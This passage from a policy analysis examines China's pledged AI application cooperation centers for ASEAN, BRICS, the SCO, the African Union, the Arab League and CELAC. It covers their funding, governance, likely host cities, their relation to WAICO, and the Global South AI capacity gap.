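The center's oldest foreign link, with Laos, predates the center itself. On February 23, 2025, about a month before Nanning announced its plan, Guangxi and Laos signed an agreement in Vientiane for a China-Laos AI Innovation Cooperation Center. Guangxi's Communist Party secretary, Chen Gang, and the Lao technology minister, Boviengkham Vongdara, witnessed the signing, according to *Guangxi Joins Hands with ASEAN to Step into the AI Era* (2025), a report by the Lao state news agency, KPL. The two sides said they wanted to build up Laos's basic AI capabilities.

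Guangxi's representatives also planned similar centers across ASEAN that would help countries develop "independent and controllable" national AI models, according to Lingua Sinica's *AI Cooperation Agreement*, a page that tracks Chinese agreements abroad. A country could run and change such a model without asking a foreign supplier. Developing one goes well beyond fitting Chinese products to local customers, and would need a good deal of computing power and skilled staff in Laos. AI Singapore's *ASEAN AI Governance Roundtable #5* (2026), a report on a March 2026 meeting in Vientiane, treats the institutional and infrastructure constraints on countries like Laos as a main question.

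It is unclear how much of the Lao center exists. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) wrote in June 2026 that the two countries had already established it, but "established" could mean anything from a signed agreement to a working office. KPL reported the signing without naming a budget, operator or staff. Lao agencies do work with Chinese AI suppliers, as the power-line model and the airport challenge show, but Chinese reports do not attribute either project to the Vientiane center.

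By September 2026 the Nanning center had offices in Vietnam, Laos and Malaysia, according to Xinhua, which did not say whether the Lao office is the same thing as the China-Laos center. Malaysia also has the data-labeling base. Guangxi says it has agreed to cooperate on AI in some form with eight ASEAN countries. Some of the center's links with ASEAN countries are in Nanning itself, where the exhibition building contains "liaison centers for ASEAN countries", according to the People's Daily.

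### Who pays and who decides

The NDRC and Guangxi launched the center without publishing a total budget. Public documents suggest that Guangxi funds a good part of the work around it through its ordinary science grants. Its 2025 call for AI projects, *2025年“人工智能+”科技计划项目申报指南*, offered up to 3 million yuan each for at most 20 AI research and demonstration projects, a maximum of 60 million yuan (about $8 million). Applicants had to be companies, universities or institutes registered in Guangxi. Each project had to put at least one application to use in the region and add at least 5 million yuan in output. The call also had a separate category for demonstrations aimed at ASEAN. The next year's guide, *2026年广西科技计划项目申报指南*, added categories for AI incubation aimed at ASEAN and for speech data in ASEAN languages.

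These conditions are normal for a regional government spending its own taxpayers' money. Under them, the main research line rewards business in Guangxi, and a Cambodian university could benefit only through a partner there. The companies and utilities involved in the Lao, Malaysian and Vietnamese projects presumably pay most of the costs.

The same two governments seem to control the center. The NDRC guides the project, and Guangxi runs it day to day. Hu Yu's title of "full-time" deputy director suggests that the director has another job, perhaps in government, which is a common arrangement in China. In a 2026 call for policy studies, *2026年度广西科技界智库重点课题申报指南*, Guangxi asked researchers to analyze the cooperation's problems and suggest improvements in matching partners, training people, recognizing each other's standards and controlling risks. The findings are meant to inform how the center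 is built.

ASEAN as an organization has no visible role in running the center. Its science committee took part in a technology forum in Guangxi on September 16 and 17, 2025, and later described the China-ASEAN AI Innovation Cooperation Center as a Chinese proposal that both sides would review further. The NDRC and Guangxi launched construction the day after the forum ended. The committee used the older name, so it may have been discussing the science officials' version of the project, and the two processes may not have been coordinated. *China-ASEAN Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Center Begins Construction* (2025), from the Lao news agency KPL, describes a more cooperative process in which China and the ASEAN member states jointly announced the start of construction.

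ASEAN countries can make requests through a regular channel between ministers, which the 2025 meeting set up, and officials from all 11 attended the second roundtable in Nanning on September 17, 2026, according to Yicai's *2026中国—东盟人工智能部长圆桌会议在南宁举行* (2026). Their requests have been fairly consistent. Vietnam Investment Review's *Vietnam attends China-ASEAN ministerial roundtable on AI* (2025) reported that Vietnam's deputy science minister asked for training and research exchanges in 2025. A year later, Thailand asked for help with skills and the design of data markets, and Singapore wanted regulators to share more of their experience, according to China News Service's report on the meeting (2026). The participants also unveiled a China-ASEAN AI academy, which may meet some of the requests for training. But a yearly meeting can't supervise a center's budget or choose its projects, and neither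 Chinese nor ASEAN accounts mention a seat for ASEAN on any governing board.

A different center in Beijing has a clearer mandate from ASEAN. China's industry ministry opened the China-ASEAN AI Industry Innovation Center there on May 24, 2026, two days before the company alliance started in Nanning. Chinese and ASEAN digital ministers had agreed on the plan in Hanoi about five months earlier, according to Seetao. ASEAN's secretary-general attended the opening, and Kao (2026), in *Opening Remarks*, presented the center as part of the ASEAN-China action plan for 2026 to 2030. Kao expected it to train ASEAN officials, company employees and students, and to display AI products for farming, health care and transport. These activities overlap a good deal with the work in Nanning. China thus has two centers for ASEAN under two ministries, and could count either or both as the ASEAN center Xi pledged.

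## Where would the other five centers be, and what exists already?

Of the other five groupings, only BRICS has a Chinese AI center that is already open. It opened in Shanghai about 18 months before Xi's pledge. In Tianjin in May 2025, Chinese officials released a construction plan for a Shanghai Cooperation Organization center, but Tianjin's own list of its institutions for the organization did not include the center in September 2026. Neither Xi's speech nor the NDRC's action plan of the same day gives a city, host country or date for the African Union, Arab League or CELAC centers.

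Chinese ministries and cities have opened several other centers for some of the same partners, on subjects including ports and primary schools. Their locations give some idea of where the remaining five AI centers might go.

### The BRICS center in Shanghai

Xi told the other BRICS leaders at their summit in Kazan, Russia, on October 23, 2024, that China had "recently launched" this center, the China-BRICS Artificial Intelligence Development and Cooperation Center, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Xi Jinping Attends the 16th BRICS Summit and Makes an Important Statement* (2024). The ministry's account doesn't give the center's location or operator. Xi also promised four other bodies that day, including a research center for deep-sea resources and a center on special economic zones.

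The Shanghai premises opened about ten weeks later, apparently on January 3, 2025. The Science and Technology Commission of Shanghai Municipality's *Shanghai unveils major AI initiatives, strengthens ties with BRICS* (2025) describes the opening as part of a conference on AI in the city. Officials there also presented platforms to make AI cheaper for local businesses and Shanghai's first demonstration sites for AI in fields such as finance and health care. The center's tasks were to put on an AI exhibition, train people from BRICS countries and create a research platform for experts from all the members. The commission counted only five members, although Egypt, Ethiopia, Iran and the United Arab Emirates had joined a year earlier. That may be an editing mistake, but it is consistent with the center having opened as part of a municipal program.

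It is less clear who runs the China-BRICS AI center. The industry ministry probably supervises it, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the ministry, probably does much of the daily work. *China-BRICS AI Development & Cooperation Centre*, a directory page from UNIDO, the UN's industrial development agency, names Wei Liang as the center's deputy director. Wei is also a vice-president of CAICT, according to China Daily's *Key alliances launched to boost China-BRICS AI cooperation* (2025). The ministry co-hosted a BRICS forum in Xiamen in September 2025 that showcased the center's recent progress, according to Zhu's *BRICS Forum in Xiamen Seals 14 Industry Deals* (2025).

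The NDRC has no visible role in the BRICS center, although it launched the Nanning center and is behind the plan for the Shanghai Cooperation Organization. If the NDRC wants its own BRICS "application cooperation center", China could end up with two BRICS centers under two ministries, as it already has for ASEAN.

#### What the alliances of July 2025 do

The center began setting up partner bodies on July 27, 2025, when it launched an "enterprise committee" at that year's WAIC. The first result was a guidance framework for AI companies that want to expand abroad. The center also presented Navigator, an AI assistant that answers questions about foreign markets using a database of AI policies, trade-zone rules and taxes in more than 30 countries and regions. Wei Kai, who heads CAICT's AI research institute, told China Daily that companies entering foreign markets need local legal and commercial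 advice, and that the database should also help assess how ready a company is to go international.

A BRICS AI Industry Collaboration Network also started the same day, as did Global-Link, an offshoot of an international AI industry alliance. China Daily did not report who belongs to them or what they are supposed to do.

This is mostly useful to exporters. A Shanghai company that wants to sell a medical AI system in Brazil can look up Brazilian rules, but a hospital in Addis Ababa deciding which system to buy will find much less that helps. Wei Kai did describe Navigator as a future assistant for "BRICS enterprises", and an Indian or Brazilian company could presumably use it too. Other members would benefit more if the database also covered how to sell AI in China and if the center advised buyers.

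A year later the center was clearly operating. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Exploring AI Governance, Shaping the BRICS Future* (2026) describes a visit by a summer school for students from BRICS countries on July 27, 2026, ten days after Xi's pledge. The visitors tried a text-to-video generator from MiniMax, a palm-payment system from Tencent, smart glasses and a robotic exoskeleton, all made by Chinese companies. The staff presented an updated Navigator and asked the students what kind of AI assistant would help them understand China. One participant called the session a "genuine two-way dialogue".

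The exhibition is therefore open and the company service exists. There is less evidence of the other two tasks, training and joint research. The staff told the students about the center's "major achievements", but the published account does not list any, and a tour with a discussion is weak evidence of training. The account also calls the site the center's "Shanghai operational base", which suggests that the center has another base, perhaps in Beijing, where CAICT has its headquarters.

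#### What BRICS leaders said in New Delhi

The BRICS summit in New Delhi on September 12 and 13, 2026, was the first after the pledge. Xi offered there to take the lead in creating a BRICS open-source AI community, to support work on large language models, and to hold seminars and training courses, according to Xinhua's *Highlights of Xi's remarks on BRICS cooperation* (2026). He also proposed a BRICS cloud platform for digital industry and an alliance for training engineers. Xinhua's summary of the AI offer mentions neither the center in Shanghai nor the one Xi had promised eight weeks earlier.

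The omission doesn't mean China has dropped the BRICS center. Leaders usually want something new to announce at a summit, and an open-source community sounds more open to India than a center in a Chinese city. But the omission is a little odd if Chinese officials regard the center as their main AI project with BRICS.

In their joint declaration, BRICS leaders stated that AI presents immense opportunities for economic growth and sustainable development for all, Zhang (2026) reported for Xinhua in *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi*. That statement doesn't commit any member to a center. The leaders had gone further on AI rules a year earlier in Rio de Janeiro, where they issued their first joint statement on AI governance. CGTN's report on it, *BRICS leaders issue landmark statement on global AI governance* (Sun, 2025), included a picture of the Shanghai center's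 logo, but the broadcaster chose the picture and it was not an endorsement by the members.

The center doesn't yet look like a joint institution. When Jiang complained in July 2026 that BRICS lacks joint platforms, the center had been open for a year and a half. He is deputy director of Fudan's BRICS research center, in the same city, so he presumably knows about the AI center. He was writing about diplomacy, not applications, but if the members ran the center together, it would be strange for him not to mention it.

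This may change in 2027, when China chairs BRICS. *Xi concludes India visit with five initiatives for greater BRICS co-op* (Xie, Zhang and Xian, 2026) quotes Mohammed Saqib of the India China Economic and Cultural Council, who expects China to put Xi's proposals into practice as chair. China could enlarge the Shanghai center, give the other members seats on a board, or just rename the center to match the pledge.

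### The plan for the Shanghai Cooperation Organization

China proposed this center for the Shanghai Cooperation Organization (SCO) almost 14 months before Xi's speech in Shanghai. On May 29, 2025, at a forum in Tianjin, officials released a "China-SCO Member States AI Application Cooperation Center Construction Plan", according to Xinhua's *China invites SCO member states to jointly build AI application center* (2025). Its goals included training people, increasing cooperation between industries and improving open-source services. Huang Ru, an NDRC official, told the forum that AI cooperation would invigorate the members' economies and help close the global digital divide.

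The NDRC and the Tianjin government co-hosted the forum, according to Lingua Sinica's *Activity Type* listing of AI forums. Ministerial-level representatives of member states attended, as did people from UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency. Chinese state media publicized the plan widely, but Lingua Sinica noted that the full text was still unavailable in March 2026, ten months later. Without it, outsiders can't check whether the plan specifies a site, what it would cost, or whether other members would help run the center.

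The name "China-SCO Member States AI Application Cooperation Center" follows the same pattern as the official name of the Nanning center, which the NDRC launched less than four months after the Tianjin forum. By September 2025, the NDRC had a standard name and a standard arrangement for two of the six groupings, with a national ministry and a local government acting together. Xi's July 2026 pledge looks like a decision to extend that model to the other four, although one of them, BRICS, already had a center from another ministry.

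Xi took up the idea himself at the organization's summit in Tianjin on August 31 and September 1, 2025. There, the members endorsed a roadmap for AI cooperation that they had agreed on in Chengdu in June, and adopted a separate statement affirming that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI. Lingua Sinica lists the center separately, as a proposal by Xi. The members had therefore committed to cooperating on AI, unlike some of the other groupings, but this did not commit them to creating or funding a center.

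#### What Tianjin's list suggests

Tianjin would be the natural site, since its government hosted the forum where officials released the plan. But a Xinhua report from September 3, 2026, gives some reason for doubt, because it lists no AI center among the "two platforms, two centers" Tianjin had for the SCO. The platforms are for green industry and the digital economy. One center is for vocational education, and the other, a China-SCO center for port economy cooperation, opened that day. The platforms and the vocational education center date from September 2025.

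The list was meant to show off the city's progress, so officials are unlikely to have left out an AI center that was already open. Tianjin probably had not opened one by early September 2026. It could still have been planning one, since the list covers only existing bodies. Some AI work may also take place within the digital economy platform.

At the 2025 summit, Xi announced three cooperation platforms and three cooperation centers for the organization. The three bodies that Tianjin opened that month were all among them. He raised the AI center separately. Tianjin acted within weeks on the promises it had been given, but it did not open the AI center, which officials had proposed before any of these. That could mean that another city will get the center, or just that the NDRC works more slowly than Tianjin's other partners.

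Beijing is the other obvious candidate. A China-SCO Basic Education Cooperation Center opened in the city's Chaoyang District on September 10, 2026, and Chinese education officials said they were ready to use AI in the cooperation, according to Xinhua's *China, SCO members deepen basic education cooperation, with AI in focus* (2026). The SCO's secretariat is also in Beijing, which is about half an hour from Tianjin by high-speed train.

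China opened the education center first, with a plan to invite education authorities from the other members to develop it afterwards. The May 2025 plan for the AI center came with a similar invitation. Partners who join then can influence a center's activities, but China has already chosen its location, staff and basic purpose.

### Related projects in Africa

China had promised Africa a related center well before July 2026. On September 5, 2024, China and African governments adopted the Beijing Action Plan for 2025 to 2027 at the Forum on China-Africa Cooperation. The plan includes a China-Africa Digital Technology Cooperation Center and 20 digital infrastructure and transformation projects, according to Lingua Sinica. The two sides also agreed to work together on digital skills, data security and rules for moving data across borders.

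Lingua Sinica writes that the agreement "established" the center, but its summary doesn't give a city, operator or opening date, and an action plan by itself doesn't create an office. The center's subject, "digital technology", is also broader than AI and includes things like fiber-optic cables and tax software. China could reasonably set up the African AI center as a department of the digital one, or count the digital one toward the AI pledge.

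The most concrete plan in Africa is for a center in a single country. South Africa and China intend to establish an Artificial Intelligence Talent Development and Innovation Centre in South Africa, according to *South Africa (SA), China widen cooperation in artificial intelligence*, published by South Africa's Department of Science, Technology and Innovation. South African deputy minister Nomalungelo Gina discussed it with Zhang Guangjun, China's vice minister of science and technology, in Wuhan on November 11, 2026. Gina said the center would help close gaps in digital skills.

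Preparatory work on the center has begun, and the department expects a Chinese technical team to visit for a preliminary assessment. The department did not announce a city, a budget or an opening date. But the center would at least be in the country it serves, and the South African government is involved before the technical assessment, while it can still influence the design.

The South African center probably isn't the one Xi promised to the African Union. The department describes it as part of the relationship between the two countries and doesn't mention the AU or the July pledge. The center's purpose is to develop skills and innovation, rather than "application", and it is backed by the science ministry, not the NDRC. If China later wants to show progress on Africa, it would probably count this center. It could also count it for BRICS, since South Africa is a member.

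At a trade fair in Hangzhou in September 2026, Alhaji Sarjoh Bah, the African Union's representative in China, called for AI systems that reflect African languages and conditions, and for local content, skills and technology transfer, according to Xinhua's *Digital trade, AI inject new momentum into China-Africa ties* (2026). He compared data to minerals and said Africa wants to stop exporting the raw material and produce "processed intelligence" itself. He also suggested linking Chinese digital trade parks with special economic zones and industrial parks in Africa.

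A cooperation center could do much of this work, but Xinhua's report doesn't mention one, either in Bah's remarks or among the projects under way. It does mention the MAZU weather warning system, which was already running in Ethiopia and Djibouti. The two aren't quite comparable, because a country can install a warning system without settling which African Union member will host it.

The action plan ends in 2027, and the next summit of the Forum on China-Africa Cooperation is due that year in the Republic of the Congo, which signed WAICO's founding agreement. The summit would be a natural time to name a site.

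### An Arab office in Hangzhou

China and the Arab states do a lot of AI business together, but the closest thing they have to a center is an Arab office in China. The Arab Federation for Digital Economy, a body linked to the Arab League's economic institutions, has set up a China headquarters in Hangzhou. Xinhua reported in Arabic on October 12, 2026, that the headquarters was announced on September 24 at a conference on China-Arab AI cooperation. Participants also announced seven agreements and projects, worth $255 million in total, in areas such as robots, smart manufacturing and investment funds.

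The headquarters is supposed to manage an industrial cooperation fund and connect Arab sovereign wealth funds, the state investment funds of countries like Saudi Arabia, with digital projects in Hangzhou. So at least part of the money would flow from the Gulf to China. That may be a sensible investment for both sides, but it is almost the reverse of capacity building, and it would do little for Yemen or Somalia, which have no such funds.

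Chinese companies are building AI infrastructure in the richer Arab countries on commercial terms. BytePlus, the business-services arm of TikTok's owner ByteDance, and the Saudi telecom company Mobily plan to invest a combined total of more than $150 million in a cloud region, a group of data centers from which customers rent computing power and AI services. The region will use Mobily's existing data centers and will be BytePlus's first in the Middle East and Africa. Tencent's cloud business has signed a preliminary agreement with another Saudi company, and Alibaba's cloud business plans to expand in the United Arab Emirates. China and Egypt also signed a memorandum on the digital economy in September.

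Xinhua's overview covers all these projects but doesn't mention an AI application center for the Arab League, which Xi had promised three months earlier. Because Xinhua is China's state news agency and the overview is about digital cooperation with Arab countries, the omission suggests that the center had made no progress that China wanted to publicize.

There is a reasonable case for a regional Arab center, and the strongest argument is language. Alaa Mamdouh Akef, an assistant professor of Arabic at Peking University, argued in November 2026 on the Chinese state website China.org.cn that China and the Arab states could together build collections of Arabic text, develop multilingual models and design educational apps for Arabic speakers. Akef wants Arab institutions to help develop the technology, not merely receive it. All 22 members of the Arab League could use shared language resources,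 so a single country would have less reason to pay for them, and a regional center could do this work better than a series of bilateral deals.

Akef cited the NDRC's July action plan as support for such cooperation. The plan encourages countries to build and share multilingual data but doesn't assign the work to an Arab center.

Yinchuan, the capital of the Ningxia region in northwestern China, would once have been the obvious Chinese host. It has held the China-Arab States Expo since 2013 and has a technology transfer center for Arab countries. Hangzhou now has a claim too because of the new headquarters, and its AI industry is much stronger than Yinchuan's.

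### No named site in Latin America and the Caribbean

The CELAC center has the least existing groundwork. Apart from its mention in Xi's list, the closest thing to it is a line in the NDRC plan about industrial cooperation platforms. Such a platform could be in São Paulo or Shanghai, or have no fixed location.

The main political agreements between China and CELAC are older than the pledge. The two sides adopted their current action plan, for 2025 to 2027, at a ministerial meeting in Beijing in May 2025, where Xi named AI as one of several new fields for cooperation. CELAC held its Bogotá summit four months before the Shanghai speech. A city or ministry in the region may since have signed an agreement in Spanish or Portuguese that attracted little notice abroad, though that would more likely be a local arrangement than a decision by all 33 CELAC governments.

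Brazil looks like the most plausible host in the region. It has the largest economy, signed WAICO's founding agreement, and has begun to work through Chinese centers of this type. Its trade and investment agency became the first foreign government institution with a presence at a BRICS service center for companies in Xiamen, according to Chinascope's *China Hosts BRICS Industrial Forum, Promotes Manufacturing and AI Cooperation*, a summary of a Xinhua report. But a center in Brazil would raise the same question as one in South Africa, because Brazil also belongs to BRICS. The smaller Caribbean countries might also get little from an institute that works mainly in Portuguese.

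No Chinese province has a link to Latin America like Guangxi's to Vietnam, but Shanghai has a direct shipping route to the Chinese-built port of Chancay in Peru, which opened in late 2024. Shanghai also already has the BRICS center, and China could put the CELAC center in the same building. That would be cheap, and Xi's wording would allow it, but it would probably disappoint anyone in Jamaica or Honduras who had read the English version of the pledge.

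### Do the centers follow trade?

The center for the Shanghai Cooperation Organization might be in Urumqi if China chose sites for their trade with the partner region, as Nanning's location suggests. Urumqi is the capital of Xinjiang, which borders three of the organization's Central Asian members and handles more of China's trade with Central Asia than any other province. However, the NDRC presented the plan in Tianjin, on the opposite side of the country.

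Trade partly explains the choice of cities. Wang Xiufeng, a deputy mayor of Tianjin, told Xinhua that the city's port is northern China's gateway to the world. The new port center will work on faster customs clearance and shipping services. Shanghai has the country's busiest port. But the places where China has held its big meetings with a region seem to be a better guide to where it puts that region's center.

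| City | Centers and offices for BRICS, the Shanghai Cooperation Organization or Arab states | Related events or institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai | BRICS AI center (2025) | WAIC; headquarters of the BRICS bank |
| Xiamen | BRICS industrial innovation center (2020); BRICS industrial competence center (2025) | BRICS summit, 2017 |
| Tianjin | Green industry and digital economy platforms, vocational education center (2025); port economy center (2026) | Shanghai Cooperation Organization summit, 2025 |
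| Hangzhou | China headquarters of the Arab Federation for Digital Economy (2026) | Global Digital Trade Expo |
| Beijing | BRICS research center (2026); Shanghai Cooperation Organization basic education center (2026) | National ministries; the organization's secretariat |

The research center in Beijing opened in January 2026 and studies "new quality productive forces", Xi's term for growth based on advanced technology. The science ministry announced the opening, according to Xinhua's *China-BRICS New Quality Productive Forces Research Center opens in Beijing* (2026). Xiamen's innovation center is the oldest in the table. Chinascope reports that it has helped arrange 138 projects worth more than 62 billion yuan (about $8.6 billion), though this total has the same weaknesses as Nanning's project counts.

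A city that hosts a summit or trade fair gains officials who know the region, contacts with the region's embassies, and an argument to use when it asks Beijing for a permanent institution. Nanning, which holds a yearly expo, also fits this pattern. The African center could therefore go to Changsha, which has hosted the China-Africa Economic and Trade Expo since 2019, or to Wuhan, where the South African and Chinese ministers met during a forum on innovation. The Arab center could go to Yinchuan or Hangzhou. These are guesses, and they could easily be wrong if a ministry prefers another city.

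If the remaining centers went to Chinese cities, the Nanning model would suit them less well. An official from Hanoi can take a short flight to Nanning and find people there who speak Vietnamese. Lima is 13 hours behind Shanghai, and the journey takes more than a day. Few small companies or public hospitals in Peru would send someone that far to see products they could watch in an online video. Such a center would mostly receive government delegations and larger companies, unless it also opened offices in the region, as the Nanning center has done.

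Local government money would matter too, and the governments of Changsha or Yinchuan, like Guangxi's, would want new business in return. Chinese cities would have little reason to pay for a center in an African or Arab country, so the money would have to come from Beijing, the host government or a development bank. Dilma Rousseff, the president of the New Development Bank, told the Xiamen forum in 2025 that poorer countries need more ways to get access to AI tools and that the bank would play an important role by supporting digital infrastructure. Her remarks are one of the few hints of where foreign funding could come from, though they are not a promise to fund a center.

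China sometimes promises centers abroad. At Kazan in 2024, Xi said China would open ten learning centers for digital education "in BRICS countries" within five years. The project with South Africa would also be in that country. Both are mainly for teaching, while the centers in Chinese cities more often display products and connect companies. If that division continues, each new center's location will be a fairly good early sign of its purpose.

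Two of the six groupings had a working AI center in early December 2026, including the one in Nanning. The table shows China's progress on the five centers other than Nanning. It includes the South African project because that might later count toward one of them.

| Status | Grouping or country | Center and location | Chinese body involved | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | BRICS | AI Development and Cooperation Center, Shanghai | CAICT, probably under the industry ministry | Whether it counts toward the pledge; results of training and research |
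| Planned | Shanghai Cooperation Organization | AI Application Cooperation Center; Tianjin is likely but unconfirmed | NDRC, with the Tianjin government | Full text of the plan, site, opening date |
| Planned, outside the pledge so far | South Africa | AI Talent Development and Innovation Centre, in South Africa | Science ministry | City, budget, opening date |
| Promised only | African Union | No site in the pledge; a digital technology center promised in 2024 may overlap | None named | Host, site, relation to the 2024 center |
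| Promised only | Arab League | No site in the pledge | None named | Host, site, relation to the Arab office in Hangzhou |
| Promised only | CELAC | No site in the pledge | None named | Host, site, which government would sign for the region |

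## How do the centers fit China's pledge to build AI capacity in the Global South?

The centers are the part of China's pledge that deals most directly with putting AI to use. The other parts are training courses, the MAZU weather-warning system and WAICO, the new intergovernmental organization in Shanghai. Chinese officials have not explained how the parts fit together. So far, the pledge offers more help with skills than with internet access, electricity or the cost of computing, but problems with these hold back the poorest countries at least as much as a lack of skills.

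### How wide the gap is

High-income countries have 17% of the world's people but account for 87% of notable AI models, 86% of start-ups and 91% of venture capital, according to the World Bank (2025). The gap is widest between low-income countries and everyone else. The study behind these percentages, the World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* (2025), puts the start-up share at 85%.

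| Measure | High-income | Upper-middle-income | Lower-middle-income | Low-income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of co-location data center capacity, June 2025 | 77% | 18% | 5% | Under 0.1% |
| Data traffic per person, 2023 | 1,400 GB | 400 GB | 100 GB | 5–6 GB |
| People who use the internet | 93% | Not given | 54% | 27% |
| People with basic digital skills | 66% | Not given | Not given | Under 5% |

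The first row covers only "co-location" centers, where companies rent space for their own servers. It leaves out the huge sites the largest technology companies build for themselves.

The World Bank classes China as an upper-middle-income country, so these figures group it with the poorer countries it is offering to help. They therefore overstate how much the other developing countries have. Middle-income countries other than China and India have 48% of the world's population but host only 3% of the world's top 500 supercomputers, with about 1% of their combined capacity.

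The World Bank says a country needs four things for AI: connectivity (internet access and reliable power), computing, "context" (data and content that suit local languages and conditions) and competency (skills). A shortage of one can make the others useless. In low-income countries, a small fixed broadband plan costs 29% of a monthly income, so a free AI model is of limited use to a family or village clinic there.

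The World Bank argues that countries could adopt electricity and cars with little adaptation, but that AI needs continual technical and cultural adjustment, and countries that can't make those adjustments risk becoming passive consumers. This argument supports the idea of application centers. A center that helped a Kenyan company retrain a model on medical notes in Swahili would address the problem. If a center in China did the retraining itself, the company would get a better product but learn little about making one.

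### From a statement of principles to a promise of centers

In his Shanghai speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI*, Xi (2026) traced China's efforts back to the Global AI Governance Initiative, which he proposed in October 2023. The initiative is a short statement of principles with no targets or deadlines. In the Chinese text, which it later submitted to a UN commission on science and technology, China (2025) begins by asking countries to give development and security equal weight and to build open, fair and effective governance through dialogue. It also urges help for developing countries and supports UN talks on an international AI institution.

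In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on AI capacity building. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said in his speech *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide* (Wang, 2024) that it passed by consensus with 143 co-sponsors. The resolution gave China's proposals broad international backing, but General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations, so it didn't oblige China or anyone else to pay for anything.

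Wang Yi announced the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan in a speech at the UN on September 25, 2024. It was the first of the documents to include a numerical target, with China pledging to hold ten workshops and seminars, mainly for developing countries, by the end of 2025. The plan has five aims and ten actions, according to Global Times' *China announces AI capacity-building action plan* (2024). The aims cover infrastructure, use of AI in industry, training, data and languages, and safety.

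Wang Yi also promised "an international cooperation platform for AI capacity building". This is the closest thing to a cooperation center in the documents China presented at the UN, though a "platform" could equally be a website or a series of meetings. His third proposal was a "group of friends", an informal club of UN members that support a cause. China and Zambia chair the group, which has grown to 80 countries and UN entities, according to *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026), an article for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank. Basu writes that this group put forward the July resolution, but Wang Yi didn't propose the group until September.

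The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) followed on July 26, 2025. It is much broader, with 13 points on subjects from energy use to technical standards. In its point on capacity building, the plan asks "leading countries in AI" to set up joint laboratories, run training programs, build shared datasets and arrange events that match suppliers with customers. Such matching is a large part of what the Nanning center does. But the plan is addressed to every country with a strong AI industry, so it is hard to judge whether China in particular has kept it.

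China presented the AI+ International Cooperation Initiative at the UN two months later, on September 23, 2025, shifting the emphasis to the use of AI. The text published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists five "campaigns", covering public well-being, science, industry, culture and talent. It contains no budget or targets, and its scope is wide enough to include projects that would have gone ahead anyway. *How China's 'AI+' initiative is powering shared global growth* (Liu, 2026), a People's Daily article by a Fudan University researcher, gives the example of farm drones in Mozambique's Gaza Province. The drones have served more than 5,000 hectares of rice, where yields rose from about 150 to over 400 kilograms per mu (a fifteenth of a hectare). Better seed, irrigation and fertilizer could explain much of that gain, and Liu does not separate their effects from those of the drones.

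The action plans of 2024 and 2025 do not mention AI cooperation centers. Neither does the AI+ initiative, although the NDRC launched construction in Nanning only five days before China presented the initiative in New York. Other ministries and local governments developed the centers separately. The BRICS center came first, in 2024, and the name "AI application cooperation center" appeared in the NDRC's 2025 plan for the Shanghai Cooperation Organization.

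Xi's July 2026 speech made the centers part of China's pledge on global capacity building. That may be why it gave so few details about them. Diplomats had spent almost three years working on the principles, but only two of the six groupings had a center or plan under the NDRC's name.

### What WAICO is for

Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO on the day China released the July 2025 action plan, just under a year before the first countries signed the founding agreement. The organization's stated purpose is to promote international cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The RCC, a body of communications agencies from former Soviet states, also lists wider access to AI technologies and services in its *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation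 Organization Established* (2026), and this is the aim closest to the work of a cooperation center.

The organization has two main organs, a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out, according to SESEC. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs did not announce a budget or a formula for members' contributions at the signing or when China ratified the agreement. As host and founder, China will presumably pay a large part of the early costs.

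WAICO is outside the UN system, according to the Chinese business news outlet Caixin Global (2026). This is slightly at odds with Wang Yi's 2024 speech, which called for a mechanism "within the U.N. framework" in which all countries take part. China can answer that the UN now has its own scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly dialogue on AI governance, and that the 2025 action plan supports both. UN secretary-general António Guterres does not seem to object. He called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

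WAICO had probably not started regular work by early December 2026. The standing committee of China's legislature did not approve the agreement until November 6, Xinhua reported. Three days later, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun still described the organization as in preparation. He said China would push it into operation and focus on "practical cooperation and capacity building" for the Global South, according to Yicai.

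No published text puts the centers under WAICO. Xi spoke about WAICO in one paragraph of his speech and announced the centers in the next, without connecting them. Before the signing, Basu predicted that China would use WAICO to expand and consolidate its AI cooperation centers, including those for BRICS and Laos. This prediction is plausible because Guo's description of WAICO's work would fit the centers well.

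If WAICO ran the centers, member governments could raise complaints through its Council and could perhaps influence which projects a center takes on, whereas ASEAN governments have no visible representation at the Nanning center. But only 13 of the African Union's 55 members had signed the WAICO agreement by the end of July, so a WAICO center for the African Union would either exclude the other 42 or serve them through an organization they had not joined.

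### Who does what in China

At least five parts of the Chinese state are working on the pledge, as well as universities and companies.

| Body | Part in the pledge |
|---|---|
| Foreign ministry | UN resolution, action plans, WAICO |
| NDRC | Nanning center, plan for the Shanghai Cooperation Organization center |
| Industry ministry and its research institute, CAICT | Second ASEAN center, in Beijing; probably the BRICS center in Shanghai |
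| China Meteorological Administration | MAZU |
| Provincial and city governments | Buildings, staff and local grants, as in Guangxi |
| Universities | Courses and research, especially at Fudan |
| Companies | AI products, installation and much of the investment |

The foreign ministry negotiates promises but lacks the money or engineers to keep them. The NDRC has more power over the economy, but it works through provinces, which want business in return. Companies need customers who can pay. This division of roles is not unusual, and it probably matters little to a Malaysian solar firm dealing with one supplier. It is a bigger problem for a government that wants several kinds of help. A health ministry in Chad that wanted training, computing power and a diagnostic system might have to approach three Chinese bodies, and Xi did not name one to coordinate them.

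### What 5,000 training places amount to

The 5,000 training places average 1,000 a year. Spread evenly over the roughly 120 countries in the six groupings, they come to about eight per country per year, or 42 over the whole period. With the developing countries outside the groupings included, the average is closer to seven a year.

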